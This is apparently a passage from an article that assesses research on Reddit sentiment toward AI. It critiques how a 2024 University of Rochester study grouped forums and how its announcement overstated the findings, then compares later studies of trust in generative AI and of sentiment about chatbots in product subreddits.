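The grouping is also a problem. The researchers classed r/Futurology as non-technical, though it is about future technology, and it supplied 46 per cent of that group's comments. The other forums in the group were r/wallstreetbets, where people discuss risky stock trades, and r/slatestarcodex, which formed around a blog whose readers take a strong interest in AI. r/singularity supplied 44 per cent of the technical group's comments, so it strongly influenced the result, but the comparison gives no separate figure for it.

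The University of Rochester's announcement of the study, *Who is more polarized about AI—the tech community or the general public?* (2024), went further than the evidence. It treats the non-technical forums as the general public, although that group was made up of futurists, stock traders and blog readers. It also describes those forums as tending to see AI as a positive force, but two of the three leaned negative, and the technical group had the more positive tone. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, suggested that technical users held stronger opinions because they knew more about AI. He may be right, but the study didn't measure users' knowledge of AI.

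The study's age is another limitation. The researchers stopped collecting comments in June 2023, before Altman made his joke and when r/singularity had about a quarter of its current membership.

### Later studies

Pessianzadeh and colleagues have a much larger and more recent sample from the forum, but they asked a narrower question. Their annotators judged whether a post expressed trust, distrust, both or neither towards generative AI or the companies that make it. They also recorded the reasons given and what kind of person was writing, such as a software developer, an artist or a teacher. Trust in individual people didn't count. A post that predicts AGI in 2027 without giving an opinion of any model or company counts as neither, so the study doesn't cover much of what makes r/singularity distinctive.

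The largest recent study of how Redditors feel about chatbots does not cover r/singularity. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They chose their 20 subreddits by searching Reddit for the names of AI companies and products, which led them to forums such as r/ChatGPT, r/ClaudeAI and r/grok. Their method for labelling sentiment was more accurate than the one used in 2023, with an F1 score of 0.82. They found that 38 per cent of posts were negative about the model they mentioned and 20 per cent were positive. Over the period, the share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27 to 46 per cent, while opinion of Anthropic's improved.

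r/singularity may not have followed the same course. People often post in a product's forum because something has stopped working, and a model that disappoints its paying users can still look like progress to someone waiting for AGI.
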